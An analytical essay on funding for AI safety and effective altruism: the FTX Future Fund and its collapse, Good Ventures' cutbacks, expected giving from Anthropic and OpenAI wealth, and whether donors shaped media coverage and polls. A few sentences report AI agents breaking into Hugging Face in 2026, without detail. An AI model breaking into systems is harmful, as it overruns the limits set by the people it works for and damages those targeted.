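Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund in February 2022. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*. Nick Beckstead, who had made grants at Open Philanthropy, ran it with William MacAskill, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Marginal Revolution's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) listed AI, biological risks, better institutions, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism itself among their interests. The team described its outlook as very similar to Open Philanthropy's, so the field's second large funder added little diversity of opinion.

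The fund tried to get more opinions by letting other people spend its money. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* explained that large funders often miss the best opportunities. The fund gave 21 part-time grantmakers, called regrantors, budgets typically of $250,000 to a few million dollars. By April there were more than 100 regrantors. They could back whatever they liked, though staff checked each proposal for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors partly according to whether it later supported the projects they had found.

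An open call, which lasted three weeks, drew over 1,700 applications. By mid-June the fund had committed about $132 million:

| Who chose | Grants and investments | Total | For AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | $11 million |
| Staff, from the open call | 69 | $27 million | $5 million |
| Staff, on their own initiative | 25 | $73 million | $5 million |

Regrantors chose most of the projects but directed less than a quarter of the money. Staff made the largest grants, some to organisations they knew well. Fortune (2022) reported that $13.9 million went to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview, which listed MacAskill and Beckstead as advisers.

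AI received only about 15 per cent of the total. The *New York Times* counted over $530 million in two years for more than 70 AI companies, laboratories, think tanks and researchers, in an article reprinted in The Seattle Times, *How the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto empire has disrupted AI*. This larger figure includes at least $500 million invested in Anthropic, which leaves around $30 million for everyone else. AI safety groups therefore lost more in expected funding than in existing support.

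FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. The fund's team resigned, and Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. More than a hundred people had been making separate decisions about grants, but they all depended on FTX, so their grants failed together.

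### Paying the money back

Grantees who had received money did not know whether they could keep it, because a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover gifts the company made before it failed to repay creditors. FTX's creditors included thousands of customers who had lost their deposits.

The FTX estate's lawyers drew up a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and started with the largest. By 2024 they had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing, according to Molly's *FTX Examiner Report*, an Open Philanthropy post on a court-appointed examiner's findings. Many people with grants under $50,000 also received demand letters.

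Effective Ventures, the umbrella organisation for the Centre for Effective Altruism, repaid $26,786,503, all the money it had received from FTX in 2022. *EV updates* reported that a law firm had found no evidence that anybody at Effective Ventures knew of the fraud. Effective Ventures then began turning its projects, including 80,000 Hours and the Centre, into separate legal entities. Sharing a legal entity had saved them administrative work, but FTX's collapse had exposed the drawbacks of tying so many organisations together.

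*BERI returns all FTX funds* reports that BERI, a charity, also gave everything back. Lightcone Infrastructure could not do the same, because it had received about $4 million and had spent or committed nearly all of it when FTX failed. Oliver Habryka said the FTX estate rejected Lightcone's settlement offer without proposing another. He also asked Open Philanthropy for money to return to FTX's creditors, and it declined. The loss of FTX's funding had left Lightcone more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

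The FTX estate filed over thirty lawsuits within a few days in November 2024, several against political committees and nonprofits, according to Molly White's newsletter on the cryptocurrency industry. The deadline for such claims was that month. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* said that other grantees should now be safe unless they had agreed to extend the deadline. A grantee in New Zealand replied that the limit there might be six years.

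### Good Ventures withdraws from some subjects

In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, stopped funding several subjects that Open Philanthropy had recommended. These subjects made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grants and less than 10 per cent of any one programme. The foundation said that working in so many areas had "stretched us too thin". It stressed that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and accepted that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good.

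Alexander Berger apologised to the grantees on the EA Forum and called such heavy reliance on one funder "a structural risk". The only affected subject his post named was whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, which Good Ventures had declined to enter. Readers worked out from what grantees told them that the others seemed to include wild animals, insects and farmed shrimp. Habryka said Lightcone had also lost Good Ventures' support. Lightcone runs LessWrong, the forum at the centre of the rationalist community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing.

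Moskovitz spent hours answering questions below the post and objected when people reduced his reasons to public relations. He said each cause also used up his energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of to spare than money. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time without becoming convinced that it deserved money ahead of chickens or pigs, and he wanted someone who felt strongly about it to take over.

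Moskovitz also felt responsible for what grantees did with his money. He disliked the rationalists' habit of judging an idea apart from its context, which he thought made room for people with fringe views. He did not want to discover that he had paid to give a platform to somebody he loathed. He said he could not choose the community's norms, but "I can control whether I fuel it".

Several people asked for a list of the excluded subjects. Moskovitz refused to explain particular decisions because he expected critics to use any further detail against him. Habryka answered that the policy looked more like a blacklist than a change of priorities, and that it would discourage people from thinking openly about unusual questions. Moskovitz accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect", though he had not intended one. Another commenter pointed out that donors would struggle to fund the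 excluded subjects without knowing what they were.

A donor is entitled to stop paying for work he does not believe in, and Good Ventures warned the affected grantees before its announcement. Its failure to publish a list of the subjects it was dropping is harder to defend. Suppose 5 groups out of 100 lose their funding, and another 20 drop a promising subject because they fear being next. Those 20 might have carried on if they had seen the list. Publishing it would have brought Moskovitz more arguments, but it would have limited the damage to the subjects he wanted to leave.

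By October 2025 Good Ventures was again open to funding work on the moral status of AI systems, and to funding more right-of-centre AI policy work. Moskovitz had never wanted to be the only large donor, and when FTX appeared he thought the field was finally getting more funders. He wrote that his power came from the lack of alternatives and that he would happily leave Open Philanthropy's board.

### What the AI companies could add

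Much larger fortunes are now appearing at the AI companies. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Transformer estimated in March 2026 that the pledge would be worth about $38 billion at the company's valuation. It was worth $112 billion at the price of November's share offering, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic is also putting 5 per cent of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, and it adds shares when employees give theirs to charity. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* reports that the company expects all these commitments to amount to roughly a fifth of its shares.

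The offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, so a fifth of the company would be worth $300 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent of OpenAI was worth about $130 billion when the company restructured in 2025. The two add up to $430 billion, the same total *The Economist* has given.

| Source | Value | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion | All seven keep their promise |
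| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion | The company pays the money out |
| Anthropic employees' gifts and matching | about $113 billion | Employees give on a very large scale |
| OpenAI Foundation | $130 billion | OpenAI keeps at least its 2025 value |

The employees' row is what remains of the fifth, and it is the least certain. The three Anthropic rows are also based on the shares' offer price, but the shares fell below it within a week.

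Even if all this wealth reaches charity, it will not arrive at once. If donors gave 5 per cent of it a year, the total would be $21.5 billion. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would get $2.15 billion, more than every funder on Manifund's list expected to give in 2026. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe expects at least $37 billion a year for all causes from the leading American AI companies.

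The giving will probably start slowly. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring. Some will use donor-advised funds and may put off choosing charities. The Public Benefit Fund is a company that Anthropic owns, so unlike an American foundation, it does not have to pay out a minimum each year or publish tax returns. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he also thinks AI gives the people it has made rich an unusual sense of peril, which should make them give sooner. Anyone at Anthropic who expects transformative AI within a few years has little reason to leave money in an account until retirement.

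This wealth is sounder than Bankman-Fried's in that Anthropic sells a real product and its employees earned their shares honestly. Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity and has written about the expected donations, told Transformer that charities would not have to return donations they had already received, even if the AI industry collapsed. They would still lose any future donations they had been expecting.

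### Health and AI on the same shares

Coefficient Giving raised GiveWell's 2026 allocation to $1 billion largely because it expected more giving later. It wrote that its expectations had "shifted a lot in just a few months" along with the value of certain assets. It did not name the assets, but shares in AI companies are the obvious candidates. If so, the budget for bed nets now depends partly on the same share prices as the budget for alignment research.

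GiveWell has also become more dependent on a single funder. Coefficient provided about a quarter of the money GiveWell directed in 2025, roughly $100 million of $418 million. The $1 billion for 2026 is about as much as GiveWell expected to grant in the whole year.

Having more donors does not make a charity much safer if they all hold the same asset. Suppose each of a charity's three donors has a 10 per cent chance of stopping next year. The chance of losing all three that year is 1 in 1,000 if their reasons for stopping are unrelated, but 1 in 10 if all three would stop for the same reason, such as a crash in Anthropic's shares.

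A crash in the value of AI companies would hurt health charities more than AI safety research. If disappointing technology caused the crash, superintelligence would probably be further away, so safety researchers would have less money but more time. Their funding would grow when AI was advancing quickly and they needed it most. Children would need as much protection from malaria after a crash as before it. Health charities therefore have more to gain than safety researchers from donors whose wealth doesn't depend on AI.

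AI safety has a different problem, since its new donors may have to fund criticism of the companies that made them rich. A commenter quoted by Transformer expects them to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer says PauseAI, MIRI and a group called Evitable are unlikely to receive much from these donors. Tallinn funds PauseAI's campaigns despite his Anthropic shares, but he had worried about AI for more than a decade before he had a financial stake in the company.

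Anthropic has promised that its Public Benefit Fund will not use the shares for lobbying or political giving. This promise will stop the company from buying influence through its charity, but it also rules out grants to lobby for laws that Anthropic opposes. If the fund became a main source of money for the field, research and services would grow, while campaigns for regulation would have to find money elsewhere. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, warned that they "tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is".

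### Would more donors help?

Coefficient has responded by bringing other donors into its own funds, which are aimed at people who can give more than $250,000 a year. Anna McKelvey, who joined its work on lead poisoning, told the Associated Press that she and her husband like to give this way because they do not have to compete for expert staff or repeat other people's research (*Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free advice*, The Independent). But a pooled fund diversifies only the source of the money, because a group that the programme officer dislikes still loses every donor who follows that officer.

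In 2024, Habryka doubted that new money given through Open Philanthropy would be free of Good Ventures' preferences, because the public would still associate every grant with Moskovitz. He thought a donor with more than about $200 million should hire some of Open Philanthropy's staff and start a separate organisation. Moskovitz agreed that other foundations would be welcome, but said that having FTX as a separate funder had not protected his reputation either.

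The Survival and Flourishing Fund's panels, and now Lightcone Commons, let independent evaluators with different views direct the same donor's money. The Future Fund's regrantors did this too, and their experience shows that the method protects a group from one person's bad judgement but not from one person's bankruptcy. A sound field needs separate sources of money as well as independent evaluators.

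Donors with a few hundred thousand dollars to give could provide both. A charity with 20 equal donors loses only 5 per cent of its income when one leaves. However, finding 20 donors takes time, and most grants cover little beyond the work itself. Ozzie Gooen, a researcher who commented on the Good Ventures decision, compared this with fast-growing companies, where sales and marketing may make up 20 to 60 per cent of costs. A large funder that wants other donors to support its grantees could pay the grantees to find them.

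In July Berger said he did not expect Coefficient to be "overwhelmingly dominant" as the new money arrived. Spending earlier is partly meant to prepare charities for other donors, but it raises their costs before those donors arrive. A charity that grows from $5 million a year to $15 million will have to dismiss most of its staff if nobody replaces the extra $10 million. Some preparations are safer because they will be useful even if donations grow only modestly. For example, GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by phone, has secured a larger supply of cheap handsets over the past year.

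An endowment is probably the best remedy for the few groups that most need independence. At a 5 per cent payout, $200 million would provide $10 million a year indefinitely, enough for a substantial organisation that reviews AI companies. Coefficient expected to spend five times that much on AI in 2026 alone. Moskovitz once proposed endowing an independent grantmaker, but his staff persuaded him that the public would still blame him for its choices. Critics in San Francisco had already held him responsible for the district attorney because of an unrelated grant to a group that later backed the man. The risk of such blame is smaller with a reviewer that has one published task than with a grantmaker that can fund anything. An endowed reviewer could become complacent, since no donor could cut it off, but it could publish a harsh report without losing income. It should replace any AI shares it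 receives with other investments, because a crash in AI shares could still close it.

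## What funders said in public, and what it changed

Donors who worry about superintelligence have funded research and tried to persuade the public that the risk is serious. Supporters think the donors warned people about a danger most experts were ignoring. Critics think they frightened people with a science-fiction scenario and drew attention away from harms AI already causes. Both sides assume the donors changed many people's minds, but this is harder to show than either side admits.

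Only some of the best-known statements came from people with ties to effective altruism.

| Date | Statement | Speaker or organiser | Tie to EA funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Launch of a Cambridge centre on existential risk | Jaan Tallinn, Huw Price, Martin Rees | Tallinn is a donor, the two professors are not |
| August to October 2014 | Warnings about superintelligence | Elon Musk | Later paid for safety research, but from outside the movement |
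| January 2015 | Open letter on AI research | Future of Life Institute | Tallinn co-founded the institute |
| 2021 | "Most Important Century" essays | Holden Karnofsky | Helped run Open Philanthropy |
| Summer 2022 | Book tour | William MacAskill | Helped run the FTX Future Fund |
| March 2023 | Letter asking for a pause | Future of Life Institute | Tallinn co-founded the institute |
| May 2023 | One-sentence statement on extinction | Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy grantee |
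| October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | Tallinn co-founded the institute |
| November 2025 | Interview with *Forbes* | Cari Tuna | Main donor, with her husband, behind Coefficient Giving |

### "Terminator studies"

In November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced plans for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Tallinn founded it with Price, a philosopher, and Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal. They listed AI alongside biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change, but did not claim that any of these would probably kill everyone. In a statement in The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk*, they called the risks "difficult to assess, but that in itself seems a cause for concern".

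Price, a Cambridge professor, tried to give the world's press a more sober account of the risk than killer robots. He said that computers could become a threat once they started directing resources towards their own goals, and compared this to the way people have endangered other animals by using up what those animals depend on, according to the Associated Press's *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012). Tallinn had made a similar argument to Karnofsky by phone and email the year before.

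Journalists still compared the plan to science fiction films. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) introduced it with the words "believe it or not" and a reference to *Terminator*. Higher Ed Dive repeated the label "Terminator studies". SiliconANGLE (2012) reported Price's warning that it would be "dangerous" to dismiss such worries next to a description of Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The founders found it much easier to get attention than to get reporters to take them seriously. A post on LessWrong, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), collected articles from the BBC, The Register and several other sites within two days.

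The movement supplied part of their early audience. The three founders lectured in Cambridge in February 2014 with the local groups of 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, as CSER's *Public Lecture* (2014) shows.

Musk reached far more people. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That October he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing it was like "summoning the demon". Musk was not an effective altruist, but many effective altruists admired Bostrom. Another outsider, Sam Altman, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a line that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes. One of the first large results of the public alarm was another AI laboratory.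 Musk and Altman helped to create OpenAI in 2015, and Musk saw it as a guard against the danger, according to The Standard.

The open letter that accompanied the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 had a very different tone and did not mention extinction. Thousands of people eventually signed it, but its wording was so broad that it is hard to tell from the signatures how many of them feared superintelligence.

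### Essays, a book and a chatbot

In 2021 Karnofsky argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that this century could be the most important in human history. He thought that if AI systems could do the work of scientists and engineers, technology might advance so quickly that people alive today would see the start of a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy. He admitted that this sounded wild, but argued that every other view of humanity's long-term future is wild too. He also explained the idea on 80,000 Hours' podcast and to Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*.

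Karnofsky had few readers compared with Musk, but some of them, including Klein, had large audiences. Klein wrote about the danger from AI in March 2023, and *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) names him among the writers who told the public that a critical mass of AI experts saw a risk to humanity's existence. But ChatGPT was already out when Klein wrote, and he might well have reached the subject without Karnofsky.

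MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022, is mainly about the moral importance of future people, with AI as one of several threats to them. *Time* put effective altruism on its cover that month, and Musk told his followers that the book was "a close match for my philosophy". In November FTX collapsed, and reporters wanted to ask MacAskill about Sam Bankman-Fried instead of the book. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, so public interest in AI took off just after the movement's best-known spokesman had become an embarrassment to it.

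### The letters of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Musk and many researchers signed, but the laboratories did not pause. Timnit Gebru and her colleagues published a reply asking people to concentrate on harms already happening.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" and compared that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement made no demand, so people who opposed a pause could sign it, and it was too short for hostile readers to dispute in detail. It was also much harder to sign insincerely than the 2015 letter, because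 it mentioned extinction, which the earlier letter had left out.

The subject soon reached the White House and Downing Street, as Huw Price noted with some surprise in *Big bang, low bar*. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that had told people to stop talking about AI doomsday, and he argued that it should take less evidence to persuade people to investigate a possible catastrophe if it would be very large. This argument supports research better than it supports headlines like "THE END OF HUMANITY", which *Time* had put on its cover in June 2023. A House of Lords committee thought such fears exaggerated but would not rule out a catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

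In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a far more drastic demand, a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed that it would be safe and the public clearly supported it. The signatories came largely from outside effective altruism and included Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

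Tuna spoke more mildly the following month. In the *Forbes* interview that Forbes India reprinted, she compared AI to nuclear energy. Early accidents led American regulators to stifle the nuclear industry, and she thought that more careful rules at the start could have prevented both the accidents and the overreaction. She worried that with AI it "might be hard for society and institutions to keep up". Business readers who dislike regulation could accept this argument, because it presents safety rules as good for the technology. Moskovitz has also explained himself in public, but his long exchange in 2024 was on the EA Forum, where most readers already knew why he worried about AI.

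### How money turns into public argument

Donors can speak in public without making a grant, but most are not experts, and listeners may wonder whether their investments influence what they say. Tallinn partly solved this problem by appearing with Price and Rees. Musk hardly needed to, since he was famous enough to make news on his own.

Donors can also pay for organisations in which scientists work on the subject and talk about it. Open Philanthropy did this with its grants to Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, Bengio's institute in Montreal and the Center for AI Safety. The timing suggests that the grants did not buy the scientists' opinions. Russell had publicly agreed that there was a problem two years before Open Philanthropy helped to launch his centre. Bengio became one of the leading scientists warning of the risk years after his institute received its grant, and he began to speak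 out only after he had seen ChatGPT. In 2023 he put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent. Hinton was working at Google until May 2023, when he resigned so that he could speak freely.

Grants to journalism, such as Coefficient's to Transformer, are more delicate. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* criticizes the press for seldom telling readers how much effective altruists and rationalists shape the debate. Outlets could easily fix that with a line disclosing who pays for a reporter's job, although readers would still have to judge whether the story was true.

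Finally, funders and their grantees have chosen words that sound less like fiction. The term "transformative AI" invites comparison with the industrial revolution rather than Skynet, and the extinction statement listed AI alongside pandemics. For a long time this had limited success even among experts. Some experts interviewed in 2022 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* still thought stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing problems, and one said the subject was so easy to talk about partly because of the "wonderful stories" in Bostrom's and Tegmark's books.

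The word "extinction" may not be very persuasive either, so donors who wanted to frighten the public may have chosen a poor way to do it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and found that extinction was the weakest theme, while jobs and children were the strongest. They argue that people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the end of humanity with their own lives.

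### Did the coverage follow the donors?

The longest record comes from the *New York Times*. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than 3 million of its articles from January 1986 to May 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid readers marked each paragraph's mood and any particular hopes or fears. The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the mid-2010s.

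That rise is based on only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, or fewer than eight a year. A mention counted if one reader out of three had marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on another topic, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the mentions were wrong.

The timing also makes it harder to credit donors with the increase in coverage, because articles about AI began to multiply in late 2009, three years before CSER was announced. Fast and Horvitz point to progress in deep learning and to a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar in California, where computer scientists had debated whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz, who works at Microsoft, helped lead that effort, so he is not a neutral judge of its importance. Still, the story shows that established researchers could get the subject onto the front page without the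 later donors' help.

The link between AI and science fiction in the paper's articles had peaked even earlier, in the early 1990s. "Doomsday" was among the keywords most associated with AI between 2010 and 2015. Tallinn, Bostrom and Musk were all speaking during those years and may well have contributed to that. Even then, optimistic articles were far more common than pessimistic ones.

ChatGPT had a much larger effect on the amount of coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares articles from before and after its release in November 2022. *Forbes*, which had already covered AI more than any other outlet in the sample, published over six times as much afterwards. Only about 1 per cent of the Fox News articles came from the first six months of the period studied. At most outlets, between half and three quarters of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT.

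*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT created the interest in AI, and that more people then began to worry about where AI was heading. This is a simpler explanation than some critics' claim that talk of extinction created the hype. It explains why AI was in the news, but not why so many of the worried people talked about extinction. The donors have a better claim to having influenced that, because groups they funded had spent years working out the argument and could explain it to reporters.

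Even so, talk of extinction did not dominate opinion pages in Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues found 318 opinion pieces that mentioned AI in leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023, of which 74 were really about it. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 and politicians 14. From 2022, the number of pieces about short-term risks grew more than the number about hypothetical or existential ones, even though Tegmark, who started the pause letter, is Swedish and sometimes appears in the national media as an expert. With so few articles, a handful of different choices by editors could have reversed the result.

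### What repeated polls show

Polls are most useful when the same organisation repeats the same question. In such polls, Americans have become more uneasy about AI but do not feel they know more about it.

| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 37%, 2021 | 50%, 2025 |
| Extremely or very worried about AI (Fox News) | 56%, late 2023 | 63%, December 2025 |
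| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 |
| Know a great deal or a good amount about AI (Quinnipiac) | 47%, April 2025 | 45%, March 2026 |

The Pew figures come from Daily Kos' *Where do people fit into an AI future?* (2025), the second row from Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, the third from Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (2026), and the last from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

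In the March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 70 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and nearly two thirds thought it would make education worse. Neither concern is about superintelligence, so most people who had turned against AI could have done so without knowing of Nick Bostrom's work on the subject.

A large majority also wanted caution long before 2026. In August 2023, 72 per cent of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The AI Policy Institute, which sponsored the poll, campaigns on the issue, but later polls by neutral organisations also showed a preference for caution.

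In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, pollsters asked directly about AI and human survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports on a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, taken from September 13 to 15, in which 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one.

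These numbers are high, but it is difficult to say how far they had risen. In March, YouGov had found that 41 per cent were concerned that a technology would end the human race. That figure is not comparable with Quinnipiac's 73 per cent, because YouGov asked whether any technology *will* end humanity, while Quinnipiac asked whether AI *could* threaten humanity, which is much easier to agree with.

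Answers to other poll questions hardly changed. Quinnipiac found in September that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good, about the same as in March. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent held that view in February. YouGov (2026) put the figure at 71 per cent in May. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that it was 64 per cent in an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre in Chicago. The wording differed a little each time, but if the September alarm had transformed opinion about the pace of AI, the October figure should have been well above the others.

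The public's fears also differ somewhat from the donors'. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent worried more about autonomous AI systems. The public is closer to the funders on policy. Eighty-six per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about 8 in 10 said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

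People had evidently heard the warnings about AI, but few treated it as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 voters in which 27 per cent thought that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named it as one of their two most important issues. The voters answered between late May and early June 2026, after more than a decade of warnings but before the summer's incidents.

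### Do stories about extinction crowd out other harms?

Critics such as Gebru fear that people who hear about extinction will care less about biased software or lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this on 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

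Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms and a third about its benefits, while the control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was and how much it would matter.

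After reading about extinction, people gave AI a higher rating for its capability to cause it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their rating of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third could easily have been due to chance. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

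One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies, and with that many tests, about three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance alone. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which is indistinguishable from no change.

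This is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry about AI. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, because participants saw five headlines once and answered straight away. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments also leave open whether talk of extinction affects funding, regulators' attention or the choice of experts. Although a voter can easily worry about two things, a committee that devotes its only hearing of the month to superintelligence has none left for facial recognition.

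In 2023, concern about extinction seems to have displaced attention to AI's present harms at particular events, but not overall. At the British government's AI summit that November, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed days earlier, covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as the most powerful models. That same week, ten American foundations announced over $200 million for work on AI's effects on people and society. Present harms were still getting money and attention, though nobody knows what these governments and foundations would have done if the extinction statement had never appeared.

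### Why September 2026 was different

Coxon's warning reached more people than any donor's had. He wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and his post passed 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 6.1 million views for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Leike was far more senior than Coxon, so neither the message nor the author's standing explains the difference.

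Coxon had better support from researchers at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team there, wrote publicly that he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, and another Anthropic researcher called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The attack on Hugging Face had also given people a real case of AI systems breaking into a company. In *America's great AI freakout has begun*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by *Hindustan Times*, a vice-president at a cybersecurity firm said the attack had changed the way his customers talked.

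Lichtenberg gives more weight to data centres. Opinion had turned against them in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71 per cent of Americans opposed having one nearby, so the public was ready to believe the worst of AI companies. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats opposition to data centres and fear of AI as separate objections that happen to have the same target. People's reasons may differ, but a voter who already resents an industry is easier to persuade that it is dangerous.

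Chance probably played a part too. The scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein describe an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it to others. A true claim can spread this way as easily as a false one, so the post's 100 million views don't show whether Coxon was right.

It is unclear whether donors arranged the publicity. Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm called DEY. had tried to book interviews for Coxon, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. The firm had worked for Yudkowsky and MIRI, both long supported by donors in this field. When Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with third parties, he answered "Not at all". If the report is accurate, that answer was misleading and his critics had a fair complaint. But DEY. had also worked for Gebru,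 one of the movement's fiercest opponents, so its clients do not all support the same cause. The email that Pirate Wires saw was about an interview for the day after the resignation. A good publicist can book interviews, but many campaigns have had publicists and almost none have reached 100 million views.

Older efforts by the same circle had reached far fewer people. Nate Soares of MIRI, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told the *Journal* that the message "never broke containment until now". That week the book sold more copies in a day than it usually did in a week, and views of the Wikipedia article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold. An Oscar-winning director, whose documentary about AI risk had come out in March to mixed reviews, also found that people suddenly wanted to talk about it.

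The coverage was often poor. On September 14, ABC and NBC both led their evening news with the danger from AI. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, Bonilla (2026), writing for a conservative media watchdog, accused the networks of echoing hysterical fears to help the AI industry capture its regulators. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026), writing from the opposite political side, also blamed the industry, for persuading reporters to repeat "doomsday gibberish". Many viewers probably came away thinking extinction was close and certain, which is more than most of the funders believe. A donor who wanted to inform people would also want the evening news to report the forecasters' much lower estimates.

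### What donors can take credit for

Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended a conference of effective altruists in October, gave the pioneers of AI safety too much credit when he told AFP that without them "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously". Hinton and Bengio changed their minds after seeing what AI could do, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face would have made news even if nobody had ever written about superintelligence.

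Donors can fairly take credit for the institutions. Tallinn helped to found CSER and the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy's money supported the group that wrote the extinction statement. Without an existing organisation to collect signatures, Hinton and the heads of the AI companies might have made separate headlines, he by resigning and they by speaking out, instead of signing one joint statement. A similar statement would probably have appeared eventually, perhaps a year or two later and with fewer names.

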